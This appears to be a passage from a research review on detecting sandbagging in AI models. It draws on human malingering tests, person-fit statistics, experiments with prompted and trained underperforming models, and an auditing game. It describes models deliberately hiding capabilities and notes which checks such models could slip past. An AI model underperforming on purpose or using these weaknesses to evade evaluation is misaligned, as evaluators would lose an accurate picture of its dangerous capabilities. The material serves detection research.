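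Adding answer options lowers the chance score, which leaves less room to score below it. On ten four-option items, someone who guesses has a 5.6% probability of getting none right, so even a score of zero isn't significantly below chance at the 5% level. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry and a novel utility* makes a related point about hearing tests, which need a suitable balance of trials and options before a low score can reveal feigning. With 100 four-option items, 17 or fewer correct answers would be significantly below chance, but a model that lowered its biology score from 80% to 40% would still be far above that cutoff.

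#### People who imitate guessing

Someone who deliberately mixes right and wrong answers may do it unnaturally. People asked to produce a random sequence of two options switch between them about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A runs test counts these switches. Over 100 answers, a 60% switch rate is about two standard deviations above chance, but over 25 it is only about one, so short tests rarely reveal the habit.

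Orthey and colleagues tried this on 73 students who pretended to be red-green colour-blind and said they had mixed their answers on purpose. Each student tried to identify the green square in 100 pairs. The researchers compared the students with simulated guessers, because a truly colour-blind person would have to guess. Under standard conditions, the total score separated the two groups barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53, while the runs test had an AUC of 0.69.

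For half the students, the researchers also varied how faint the squares were. This made some pairs look harder, although it would make no difference to someone who could not tell the colours apart. Faintness had a statistically significant effect on the answers of about 28% of these students, compared with the 5% expected from guessers. Some did better on the clearer squares and others did worse, so they evidently had different ideas of how a colour-blind person would respond.

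These results are modest, and a language model might do better than the students. A model with access to a random number generator could mix its answers without switching too often.

#### Easy items and performance curves

A simple formula shows why clinicians also look at easy items. Suppose an examinee knows the answer to a two-option item with probability k, guesses otherwise, and deliberately spoils a share s of the answers they know. The probability of a correct answer is

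P = k(1 − s) + (1 − k)/2 = 1/2 + k(1/2 − s)

| Share of known answers spoiled | Easy items, k = 1 | Medium items, k = 0.5 | Very hard items, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 35% | 50% |

An examinee who deliberately gets wrong 80% of the items they know scores below chance and does better as the items get harder. Orthey and colleagues describe an earlier study in which malingerers showed this reversed pattern. At 50%, the examinee looks like someone guessing throughout. At 20%, accuracy falls with difficulty as it normally does, and the only clue is that accuracy on the easy items is too low.

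Clinicians use that clue in tests that look difficult but that even impaired patients can pass. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, in which patients study 50 line drawings and then pick each one out from a pair. A score of 45 or less on the later trials is a reason to suspect malingering, even though it may be far above chance.

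This catches many more feigners than a below-chance rule. *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* reports an experiment in which 16 of 20 people told to fake memory problems failed the test and no honest participant did. There were only about 20 honest participants, so the true false-positive rate could be above 10%. Afterwards, eight of the feigners identified it as a test designed to catch them. A model that can recognise evaluations might also spot unusually easy questions and answer those honestly.

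The Validity Indicator Profile (VIP), developed by the psychologist Richard Frederick, measures accuracy across the whole range of difficulty. It has 100 picture puzzles and 78 vocabulary questions, each with two options. The scoring program orders the items from easiest to hardest and plots a running average of the examinee's accuracy. An honest examinee's curve should start high, fall around the limit of their ability and level off near chance.

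Frederick and Crosby (2000), in *Development and Validation of the Validity Indicator Profile*, divide examinees into four groups by how hard they try and whether they mean to answer correctly. Compliant examinees try hard to answer correctly, while careless ones want to be right but make little effort. Malingerers work at giving wrong answers. "Irrelevant" responders also mean to be wrong, but they make little effort and may answer at random.

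Gamache's *Validity Indicator Profile resources* reviews the test's validation results. On the puzzles, the test flagged all the randomly generated answer sheets and 75% of the people told to feign inability, who could earn $50 for their school if they escaped detection. But it flagged only 45% of suspected malingerers on the puzzles and 27% on the vocabulary questions. Nobody knew for certain that these people were malingering, so the low rates may partly reflect mistaken suspicions.

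Frederick had set the cutoffs to misclassify 10% of honest examinees. In the new sample, the false-positive rate was 14% for the puzzles and 17% for the vocabulary questions. Among patients with brain injuries, the rate for the puzzles was 26%, mostly because the test classified these patients as careless. An honest model with an unusual training history could be misclassified in the same way.

People who feign impairment have to guess how difficulty affects a genuinely impaired person, just as a sandbagging model has to guess how it affects a weaker model. Orthey and colleagues describe a patient who had to remember a five-digit number for 5, 10 or 15 seconds and then pick it from two options. The task was so easy that a five-year-old did better than chance at every interval. The patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after 10 and 15, apparently believing that longer delays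 should cause more failures.

### Failing on purpose in an adaptive test

Some human examinees have a reason to fail items on an adaptive test deliberately, even though they want a higher final score. If the test lets them change their answers at the end, they can get every item wrong, receive easier and easier items, and then go back and correct everything. Howard Wainer described this strategy in 1993.

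Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, found that a cheat using this strategy on a 30-item test could gain at most 0.2 units on the ability scale. Very able examinees always lost, because a perfect score on easy items is weak evidence of high ability. Anyone who left the test without correcting the answers could lose eight units or more.

*Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates* (Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues, 1999) tested whether examinees could inflate their ability estimates by using the option to review their answers. In both simulations and live tests, this strategy raised some estimates and lowered others, depending partly on the examinee's ability and the method used to estimate it.

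*Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports greater damage in a simulation of 10,000 examinees. When everyone used Wainer's strategy on a 30-item test with unrestricted review, the correlation between estimated and true ability fell from 0.98 to 0.83. Many estimates were too high, probably in part because the scoring rule assigned an ability of 3.5 to anyone with a perfect score, however easy the items were. The average standard error rose from 0.21 to 2.75, so an examiner would at least have known that the estimates were imprecise. Allowing examinees to change answers only within blocks of five items brought the correlation back to 0.97.

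Honest examinees rarely cause such problems. In *The Effect of Review on Student Ability and Test Efficiency*, Lunz, Bergstrom and Wright let 220 students review their answers in a live adaptive test, and their ability estimates before and after review correlated at 0.98.

A sandbagging model would carry out only the first half of Wainer's strategy, steering the test towards easy items but leaving its wrong answers in place. If an evaluator later gets the model to try harder, they should run a new adaptive test rather than reuse the old items, which are too easy to measure its ability precisely. Suppose the model's true ability is 1.5, but it pretended to be at −0.5 and received 40 items at that level, each with a discrimination of 1.5. Even if it then answered those items honestly, the standard error would be about 0.50, compared with 0.21 for 40 items matched to its true ability.

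### What happens after a flag

Human testing organisations usually treat an unusual pattern as a reason to investigate. The licensing organisation behind Gorney and colleagues' data identified the 48 likely cheaters only after statistical analysis and a careful investigation. Gamache advises against using the VIP as the only evidence of how a patient approached the test.

How far a flag can be trusted depends partly on how common feigning is. Pearson cites a review of more than 30,000 cases that put feigned cognitive impairment at about 30% of disability cases and 8% of general medical cases. The VIP's puzzles detect 73.5% of invalid performances and wrongly flag 14.3% of valid ones. If those rates held in both settings, the chance that a flagged person was feigning would be 69% in a disability case but only 31% in a general medical case. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how common sandbagging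 is among AI models.

Pearson's chapter quotes a warning that passing such a test usually shows only that the person did not grossly underperform on it.

Courts can take much longer to decide whether someone is feigning. Charles Greer, arraigned in the United States in 1994 on kidnapping and firearms charges, had three hearings on whether he was fit to stand trial. The judge found him fit at the first, unfit at the second and, after his second stay in a federal medical centre, fit and malingering at the third. The court later increased his sentence from 185 to 210 months because he had obstructed justice by feigning.

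Retesting can provide much better evidence than a single set of answers, at least for detecting cheating. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for Chicago classrooms where teachers had altered their pupils' answers. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* explains that the signs included identical blocks of answers and pupils who got easy questions wrong but hard ones right. Jacob and Levitt also looked for large score gains that disappeared the following year. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* reports that they found evidence of cheating in 3 to 5% of elementary classrooms.

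In spring 2002, the school district retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, report that scores fell by more than a year's normal progress in the classrooms they had flagged. Classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, as did classrooms chosen at random. A harder test or a bad day is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

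Supervision lowered the scores because it removed the teachers' help. It would not make someone feigning inability try harder, and a sandbagging model could fail the second test too. The evaluator would need to elicit the model's hidden capability to get a different result.

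## Experiments on models told to underperform

The simplest way to make a language model sandbag is to tell it to. A researcher runs the same test with and without an instruction to underperform in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the user's question. As in studies that ask volunteers to feign an impairment, the researcher knows which answers are honest. The method also shares a weakness with those studies, because a model following an order to do badly may be clumsier than one with its own reason to hide something.

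A limited search found only one such experiment that used l_z, and its models were told to act more cautiously than usual, not to hide a skill. The experiments on capability questions use simpler checks, such as whether a model scores below chance or picks one answer letter too often.

### An audit of feigned caution

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 196 harmful requests from HarmBench. Their system prompts told each model that it was being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. The team framed each prompt as a plain instruction, a persona or an incentive.

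Each framing came in three scopes: uniform, targeted and triggered. The targeted prompts applied only to the category of harm in which the model was weakest. Each combination of framing and scope was run 10 or 11 times, for a total of 92 runs.

The auditor didn't know which runs were sandbagged and had no honest answers from the suspect model to compare them with. The cutoff was an l_z of −0.87, the 10th percentile of 171 honest models, which sets the false-positive rate at 10%. The textbook cutoff for a 10% rate is −1.28, which would probably have flagged fewer of the honest models.

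| Prompt framing | Targeted | Triggered | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Persona | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Incentive | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All runs flagged | 90% | 97% | 35% |

These percentages are rough because each scope had only about 30 runs. The 95% confidence intervals are about 74 to 98% for targeted runs, 83 to 100% for triggered runs and 19 to 55% for uniform runs. They would be wider if the experiment reused the same models under several framings, because those runs wouldn't be independent.

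Selective sandbagging stood out because the models refused requests they would normally answer, while behaving as usual on the rest. A few such refusals can make a model's whole response pattern improbable.

Most uniform runs looked like honest runs by a more cautious model, as we would expect from the identification limit. Under the incentive framing, however, seven of ten uniform runs were flagged. The models may have refused an unusual mix of requests under that prompt, but ten runs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

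Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated part of the audit with a subsample of 100 requests. Under the plain framing, l_z flagged 11 of 11 targeted runs and 1 of 11 uniform runs, so halving the test did not visibly worsen the check. But the test was not adaptive, and an adaptive test would have dropped most of the very easy and very hard items, so the audit doesn't show that one short adaptive test can both measure a model and check its honesty.

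### Using earlier results

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked for uniform sandbagging by comparing each model's estimated ability on 40 items with its earlier estimate. Uniform sandbagging moved the estimate by a median of 1.69 units and by as much as 3.94, and the check flagged 84% of those runs. Targeted and triggered sandbagging moved it by only 0.24 to 0.35 units, which is hard to detect with 40 items.

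The ability check and l_z complement each other well. The ability check caught all 17 uniform runs that l_z missed under the plain and persona framings. A rule that flags a run if either check flags it caught 94 to 97% of runs in every scope.

Such a rule also raises more false alarms. If the ability check wrongly flagged 5% of honest models and its errors were independent of l_z's, the two checks together would wrongly flag 14.5%. The rule also needs an earlier estimate of the model's ability from honest answers, which the researchers had because they could run each model without the sandbagging prompt.

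#### Response fingerprints

The third check, called a response fingerprint, compares the new answers item by item with stored answers and finds the stored model that agrees with them most. This is useful when two models are too close in ability for an ability test to separate. A 40-item ability test could distinguish all but 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs among 134 models on at least one of the eight benchmarks. Those 41 pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items across all the benchmarks.

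Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the method by collecting new answers to 500 items from each of 16 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach hosted models. The method correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. It did not separate two catalogue entries that seem to have been the same model under different names. The two entries' answers differed on 8.0 to 9.4% of items, less than the 10.0 to 10.2% on which each entry differed from its own earlier answers.

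A model's answers can vary between runs, so the evaluator has to know how much variation is normal. On Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests, the scored answers changed on a median of 2.8% of items between runs. On TruthfulQA the figure was 25%, because the automatic scoring compares texts for similarity and small changes in wording can turn a pass into a failure. This noise could also distort person-fit statistics, though it should be less of a problem with multiple-choice questions that have a fixed answer key.

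One endpoint's TruthfulQA results differed on 33.6% of items from those of two months earlier, whereas ordinary variation for that comparison was about 2%, so something had changed behind the same model name. The provider might have replaced the model, altered the software that runs it or routed requests elsewhere. A model that had started to sandbag could also produce a mismatch. A fingerprint can show that earlier results no longer describe the system under test, but finding out why takes further work.

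### From feigned caution to hidden skill

HarmBench scores refusing a harmful request as correct. The sandbagging models were prompted to refuse more often, so their estimated ability rose. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, sandbagging would lower it. The audit is direct evidence about models that act safer under test than they otherwise would, which is a real worry, but not about models that hide what they know.

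l_z works the same way for unexpected failures as for unexpected passes. If we swap passes with failures and reverse the signs of ability and difficulty, the 2PL gives the same probabilities as before. For example, if a model passes an item it had a 10% chance of passing, W, the numerator of l_z, falls by exactly as much as if it fails an item it had a 90% chance of passing. On a multiple-choice test, unexpected failures might even be easier to detect than unexpected passes, because some of those passes are lucky guesses.

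Faking caution is different from faking ignorance, though. A model can appear cautious by refusing every request in a category, without knowing which requests other models refuse. To appear ignorant, it has to choose how many questions to get wrong and which ones. The HarmBench results don't show whether this would make it easier or harder to catch, which depends on how well it chooses.

The targeted runs also favoured detection because they used each model's weakest category, where many answers could change. A model that normally refuses 12 of 30 requests changes 18 answers by refusing them all, whereas one that normally refuses 27 changes only three, which would be much harder to detect with l_z. Evaluators might have a similar advantage with a model hiding a dangerous skill, since it would have most reason to hide a topic it knows well.

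Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the behaviour they detected "naive sandbagging". They say that prompted models may be easier to catch than models that vary their answers more cleverly, and that they haven't tested a model trained to evade their checks. Their prompts asked models to change their behaviour, but not to imitate the response pattern of an honest model. Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, studied models trained to copy the outputs of a weaker model.

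### How often a flag would be right

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 models, of which ten are sandbagging selectively. A check that detects 90% of them flags nine. With a false-positive rate of 10%, it also flags 99 of the 990 honest models. Only nine of the 108 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

If one model in ten were sandbagging, half the flags would be correct. The true share is unknown, but the false alarms may still be tolerable. A developer that tests ten models a year, none of them sandbagging, would see about one false alarm, and investigating it might be a small burden compared with missing a dangerous capability.

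Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% while still detecting 90% of sandbaggers would raise the share of correct flags to about 48% if one model in a hundred were sandbagging. But a stricter cutoff would also miss more sandbaggers, and 171 honest models are too few to set one accurately, because 1% of them is fewer than two models.

If a second check of the same quality also flagged the model, the probability that it was sandbagging would rise to about 45%, and a third flag would raise it to about 88%. These figures hold only if the checks' errors are independent. A model that isn't sandbagging might fail several person-fit tests because its training data was unusual, so a different kind of evidence is more informative than a repeat of the first test.

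Passing is stronger evidence against selective sandbagging than against uniform sandbagging. In the example, only one of the 892 models that pass is a selective sandbagger, so passing lowers the chance that a model is sandbagging from 1% to about 0.1%. If the ten sandbaggers were instead uniform, and the test detected 35% of them, passing would lower that chance only to about 0.7%.

### Below-chance scores and favourite letters

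Experiments on capability questions have mostly used multiple-choice tests. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried to adapt the below-chance test for feigning in human patients to language models.

The study tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, which are small by current standards. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Every question had ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. The system prompt told the models to underperform deliberately and answer like a much weaker model. Each question came in a separate conversation, as is common in benchmarks, so a model couldn't keep count of how many it had already got wrong.

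Cacioli preregistered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data. The method would pass its first test if at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, but none did. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama-3-8B on law.

Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform, giving the same answer as before to 61–89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama's accuracy did fall, from 57.6 to 41.8% in psychology and from 27.4 to 16.6% in physics, but this was because it shifted towards the middle options, choosing E for 31.8% of questions and F for 26.1%, rather than because it avoided the right answers.

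Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its answers over the letters. If s is the share of answers on a letter, the version used here is

entropy = −Σ s · log s / log 10

with the sum running over all ten letters. It is 1 if the model uses every letter equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. A model that chose E half the time and spread the rest evenly would score about 0.78. Llama's entropy fell from 0.977 when it answered honestly to 0.793 when told to underperform.

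This habit sometimes raised accuracy. On physics questions whose right answer was E, Llama scored 32.7 percentage points higher when told to do badly.

Cacioli also told the models to pick the option they thought least likely to be correct. With this instruction, Qwen scored 2.4% in economics and Phi scored 3.0%, far below chance. Both models could use their knowledge to avoid right answers, but they didn't do so when given a general request to underperform. Llama stayed above 10% in every subject even with the more specific instruction.

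#### The rotation control

Llama may have picked E and F so often because the benchmark happened to have tempting wrong answers in those places, not because of the letters themselves. Cacioli's follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, tested this by rotating the options. For each question, all ten options moved by the same randomly chosen number of places, so the text that had been under E was now under another letter.

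Only Llama changed its behaviour enough to be worth analysing. Under the sandbagging prompt, its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7% and its entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681. This was a larger drop than in the earlier study, although the model and the questions were the same.

Llama chose E for 51.2% of questions before rotation and 49.9% after, whereas rotation should have scattered a preference that followed the text. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.027 between the answers before and after rotation and 0.386 between honest and sandbagged answers. After rotation, Llama got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

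The individual answers were less regular. After rotation, Llama kept the same letter on 37.3% of questions and the same answer text on 19.7%. On the rest, it did neither. Cacioli's preregistered rule required the same letter on at least 50% of questions to confirm that Llama was following position, and it classed this result as ambiguous. The overall distribution is more convincing because Llama kept choosing the middle letters, although the questions on which it chose them changed with the answer text at each letter.

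An evaluator can count answer letters without IRT calibration, but it is not yet clear how many honest models this check would flag. The effect appeared in one small model out of three, and other stressful or adversarial prompts might cause it too. If the test is well calibrated, person-fit statistics should also show that this behaviour is improbable, because a model answering by position gets hard questions right when the answer is E and easy ones wrong when the answer is A.

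#### Does difficulty still matter?

Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, came closer to a person-fit test by testing whether the models still did worse on hard questions. This third preregistered study gave six instructions to two Llama models of 8 billion parameters. For each, it measured the correlation between a question's difficulty and whether the model answered it correctly. A clearly negative correlation means the model was still responding to the questions' content.

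| Instruction | Accuracy | Entropy | Correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 38.4% | 0.97 | |
| Vague adversarial instruction | 29.9% | 0.92 | −0.57 |
| Deliberately underperform | 21.7% | 0.70 | −0.37 |
| Imitate a less capable model | 14.2% | 0.53 | −0.18 |
| Identify the right answer, then avoid it | 9.9% | 0.01 | +0.07 |

These figures are for Llama-3-8B, and those for Llama-3.1-8B were broadly similar. The vague instruction lowered accuracy by more than eight points, but entropy stayed above Cacioli's warning threshold of 0.90. When the model was told to underperform, its answers were concentrated on one letter, though question difficulty still affected the results.

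The last instruction in the table told the model to find the right answer and then avoid it. Given this instruction, Llama-3-8B answered with the letter I on 99.9% of the questions. It gave the same letter when it received no question, so it seems to have stopped using the questions.

Cacioli classified each condition by letter use and by the correlation with difficulty. The two checks agreed in only three of the six conditions for each model. They detect partly different things, which is a reason to use both.

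The difficulty measure is much cruder than an IRT difficulty because each model gave only one honest answer per question. A question counted as "hard" if the same model had got it wrong when it was trying. An evaluator who had a suspect model's honest answers would not need this measure, since they could compare its honest score with its test score. Averaging difficulty over both Llama models barely changed the correlations, which is some evidence that other models' answers could replace the suspect model's own.

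### Stronger models and calibrated questions

Larger models can behave differently. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) told two frontier models to answer 250 four-option reasoning questions at a given percentage of their ability.

| Requested share of normal ability | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
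| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | |

Neither model came close to the requested scores. Both stayed near their normal accuracy when asked for scores as low as 60%, then fell sharply when asked for lower ones. A score of 1.2% is three right answers out of 250, far fewer than a model would get by guessing.

Gan and colleagues make that argument precise. Let p be the share of questions whose right answer is a given letter, and q the share of a model's answers on that letter. If the model's choices have nothing to do with the right answers, its expected accuracy is

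Σ p · q

summed over the four letters. This is a weighted average of the values of p, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. On this test the smallest was 23.7%, for the letter D. An accuracy far below that means that the model was using knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. The 22.4% score is too close to the limit to prove anything, since a guesser could easily miss three or four more questions than expected.

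Cacioli's failure to find below-chance scores therefore doesn't extend to all models. The method can detect deliberate underperformance in strong models, at least when they give too many wrong answers. It provides no information about a model whose score stays above the limit. It also doesn't show that the model acted on a goal of its own, because the researchers had told it to do badly.

Telling GPT-5.6 to answer as a beginner student produced a much more believable result. Its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 32.0%, and its 250 answers were spread over the four letters as 65, 73, 50 and 62, for an entropy of about 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. Neither a below-chance test nor a count of letters would catch this. A person-fit statistic might, if the model's errors fell on different questions from a real beginner's, but 32% is so close to the 25% expected from guessing that there may be little pattern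 left to analyse.

The same study comes closest to applying person fit to capability questions, though it used a trained model instead of a prompted one. Gan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the answers of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, and adjusted the training strength until the two models scored about the same. They then compared the models' accuracy on questions whose difficulty they had estimated with a 2PL model.

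| Model | Overall | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained down | 75% | 78% | 80% | 41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, honestly weaker | 73% | 83% | 87% | 15% |

The model trained to underperform did better on hard questions and worse on easy ones than an honest weaker model would. Its correlation between difficulty and correct answers was −0.35, compared with −0.60 for the honest weaker model and −0.27 for a version that lost accuracy at random. It also chose one letter for 46% of its answers, while the weaker model never used any letter for more than 28%. When Gan and colleagues pushed the score lower, the share of answers on one letter rose as high as 97%.

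These are the differences that person-fit statistics measure, so the result is encouraging for IRT. But Gan and colleagues compared group averages and didn't compute l_z or set a cutoff, so they report no detection or false-positive rate. Their calibration used only 12 sets of answers, from six Qwen models at two settings each. In a simulation, a calibration of about that size recovered the order of the item difficulties well (correlation 0.93), but the item discriminations less well (about 0.60). l_z needs both, so it would require a larger calibration group.

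On tasks that required calling software tools, the trained-down Qwen model looked much more like the weaker model and made similar kinds of mistakes. Its correlation with difficulty was strong, at −0.69. Tool calls have no answer letters for the model to default to. Gan and colleagues got this result only within the Qwen family, and a repeat with Llama was inconclusive, but it suggests that checks that work on multiple-choice questions may not work on agent tasks.

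A limited search found no experiment that computed a person-fit statistic for a model hiding its knowledge on a dangerous-capability test. A first attempt is possible because WMDP-Bio already has calibrated items and researchers can use a system prompt to tell a model to fail the virology questions. The comparison group of models answering honestly would have to include some that know little virology, or the experiment would make detection look easier than it is.

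### Formal and casual wordings

An evaluator can also change a question's style without changing its content. A small experiment used two versions of each question from a biosecurity benchmark, a formal one that resembled an exam question and a casual one that resembled a message from an ordinary user. The system prompt told three models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to answer wrongly if a question looked like a laboratory's test of their capabilities and correctly otherwise.

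With the sandbagging prompt, accuracy was more than 50% lower on the formal versions than on the casual ones. Without the prompt, accuracy was similar on both, so the formal questions were not simply harder. Accuracy on the casual questions also dropped when a note said they were part of an evaluation.

The check was quite likely to succeed, because the prompt told the models to use the same distinction that the check looks for. A model that sandbagged without being told to might decide what to hide by topic and fail both versions. It might also recognise a casual question about dangerous biology as a test. The scores left out refusals, which would be a problem if a model refused one version more often than the other.

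Even so, the method avoids the identification limit, as elicitation does, and it doesn't need past honest results. Suppose a model answers 20 questions correctly in only one of the two wordings, and for 17 of them it is the casual wording. If the wordings were equally hard and the model treated them alike, 17 or more of the 20 would favour the casual wording about once in 770 times.

IRT could extend this to tests in which the formal and casual sets contain different questions. The evaluator would calibrate both sets on one scale, estimate the model's ability from each, and test whether the estimates differ, much as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared a model with its own past performance. Using different questions would also make it harder for the model to notice that it was being tested on the same thing twice.

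## Blinded trials on models trained to underperform, and current practice

When a model is prompted to underperform, an evaluator can read the instruction in the prompt. Training can produce the same behaviour without leaving an instruction to find. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues reported a trial in which a team of evaluators had to pick out models trained to underperform from a mixed group.

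### The auditing game

The trial was a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team supplied five models and chose the tests, which covered general reasoning, programming, expert-level science questions, cyber-security challenges and tic-tac-toe. Two of the models held back, Cedar on many of the tests and Oak only on the cyber-security challenges. To prove that these two had the ability they were hiding, the red team had to show that each scored at least ten percentage points higher on some test under a condition that only the red team knew. The other three models were honest, though some had odd but harmless habits that could make them look suspicious.

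The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It could also compare the models with one small model it knew to be honest. It then had 80 more hours in which it could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to every honest model.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Blue team's probability, without training access | With training access |
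|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on the cyber test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

Without training access, the team classified one model of five correctly. With it, the team got two right, Cedar and Maple, but now misclassified Oak. Flipping a coin for each model would give 2.5 on average, but five models are too few to show that the team was worse than chance. Its confidence is more informative than its score. It rated every honest model above 90% and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because the rules rewarded extreme ones, but the team also ranked the models in the wrong order.

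Checks on outputs failed when a model behaved like a genuinely weaker one. Evidence from inside the models was somewhat better. The blue team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave clearly raised scores for Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to harmless habits in other models, and the team didn't trust the results enough to act on them.

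A practice game with five simpler models had gone much better. In 40 person-hours, the team caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and had no false positives. One of the two sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. The prompted models on which l_z achieved high detection rates are probably closer to this easier case.

### What response patterns might have added

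The blue team didn't compute any person-fit statistics, so the game doesn't measure how well they work. For Cedar, though, theory fairly clearly predicts that l_z would have had less evidence to detect the more closely Cedar imitated a weaker model, because an exact imitation gives the same answers as the weaker model.

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, one of the studies of favourite answer letters, is slightly more encouraging. It suggests that checking the distribution of answers could work where accuracy checks failed, if sandbagging distorts that distribution regardless of accuracy. That may be so, but the small model that favoured the letter E had been instructed to sandbag, and there is no particular reason to expect the same habit in Cedar.

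Oak held back on one test out of several, so an evaluator could predict its cyber score from its other scores and look for a shortfall. The true shortfall was 13 percentage points on 78 challenges. If an honest model would pass half of them, its score would have a standard error of about 5.7 points from chance alone. The shortfall would then be 2.3 standard errors, even for an evaluator who knew the expected score exactly. If the prediction from the other tests is typically off by ten points, the shortfall drops to 1.1 standard errors, and many honest models would show one as large.

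Person-fit statistics might have been more useful for clearing honest models. Yew was the same small model that the team was using as its honest reference, made to look larger. The team expected more from a model of its apparent size and found its repeated failed strategies suspicious. But its answers would have been as statistically normal as the reference model's. An automated transcript reader also treated Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as suspicious, on the theory that a model might aim for exactly half. Nobody had worked out how often an honest model scores close to 50%, which calibrating a statistic would have required.

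A team that relied only on l_z might well have cleared Cedar as well as all three honest models, which would have improved its score but been bad for safety.

Someone could check these predictions with fairly little work. Taylor and colleagues released the models and a selection of the evaluation logs, but the check also needs answers to the same questions from a group of honest models. The blue team couldn't have used such a group under the game's rules, which let it compare each suspect only with the one reference model.

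### Elicitation

The blue team finally exposed Cedar by training it. For each test, the team took one question that the suspect model had struggled with and a transcript of a stronger model solving it. The team trained the suspect model on that transcript many times, measured its test score at several stages and kept the largest gain. One worked example contains far too little to teach a model chemistry or programming, so the team expected large gains only from models that already had the ability.

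This restored Cedar's performance on every test where it had held back, with scores above those in the red team's honest condition. The team ran out of time before training Oak on a cyber example, but Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points. They think this would have been enough to conclude that Oak was deliberately underperforming.

Honest models improved too. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and the reference model gained ten on part of the reasoning test. Tic-tac-toe scores mostly jumped to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always plays the same way and a model can win by repeating the moves in the example. The practice of keeping the best stage would also inflate the gains a bit. If a model's true score stays at 50% and the evaluator picks the best of ten independent results on 100 questions, the winner will be about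 7.7 points too high on average. (Stages of one training run that answer the same questions would vary less than that.)

The size of a gain doesn't show how much a model was hiding. Oak gained 35 points, nearly three times its actual shortfall of 13.

Removing sandbagging therefore proved easier than detecting it. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model is dangerous can use the higher score without knowing why it rose. If some of the gain is real learning, the developer may adopt more safeguards than it needs, but that is usually a less serious mistake than adopting too few. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers look into routinely removing sandbagging in dangerous-capability evaluations. They still want better detection, because a model that deliberately hides its abilities raises concerns beyond one test score.

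#### Weaker forms of elicitation

Simpler methods did worse. The blue team tried sixteen system prompts and also put worked examples in the prompt. Cedar gained less from these than Yew and the reference model did, and some honest models improved after prompts that had nothing to do with the test, including Bible verses.

Training on a different test from the one in question worked only on models that sandbagged broadly. Training on a science example raised Cedar's cyber score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. Oak showed almost no such transfer, which is partly why the team cleared it of sandbagging. An evaluator worried about virology would therefore need a correct virology demonstration to train the model on.

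Taylor and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the models' weights, since noise might disrupt the underperformance before the skill. They divided the best score under noise by the normal score. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it wasn't, a difference too small to rely on. In models prompted to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2.

Even training on the right task may be less reliable than these results suggest. The red team trained both sandbaggers from one base model to follow a fixed policy, and it may be easier to elicit full performance from such models than from one that holds back for its own reasons. Demonstrations are also hard to write for open-ended research tasks, and training a reasoning model to imitate another model's worked solution can disrupt its own reasoning.

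#### Interventions inside the model

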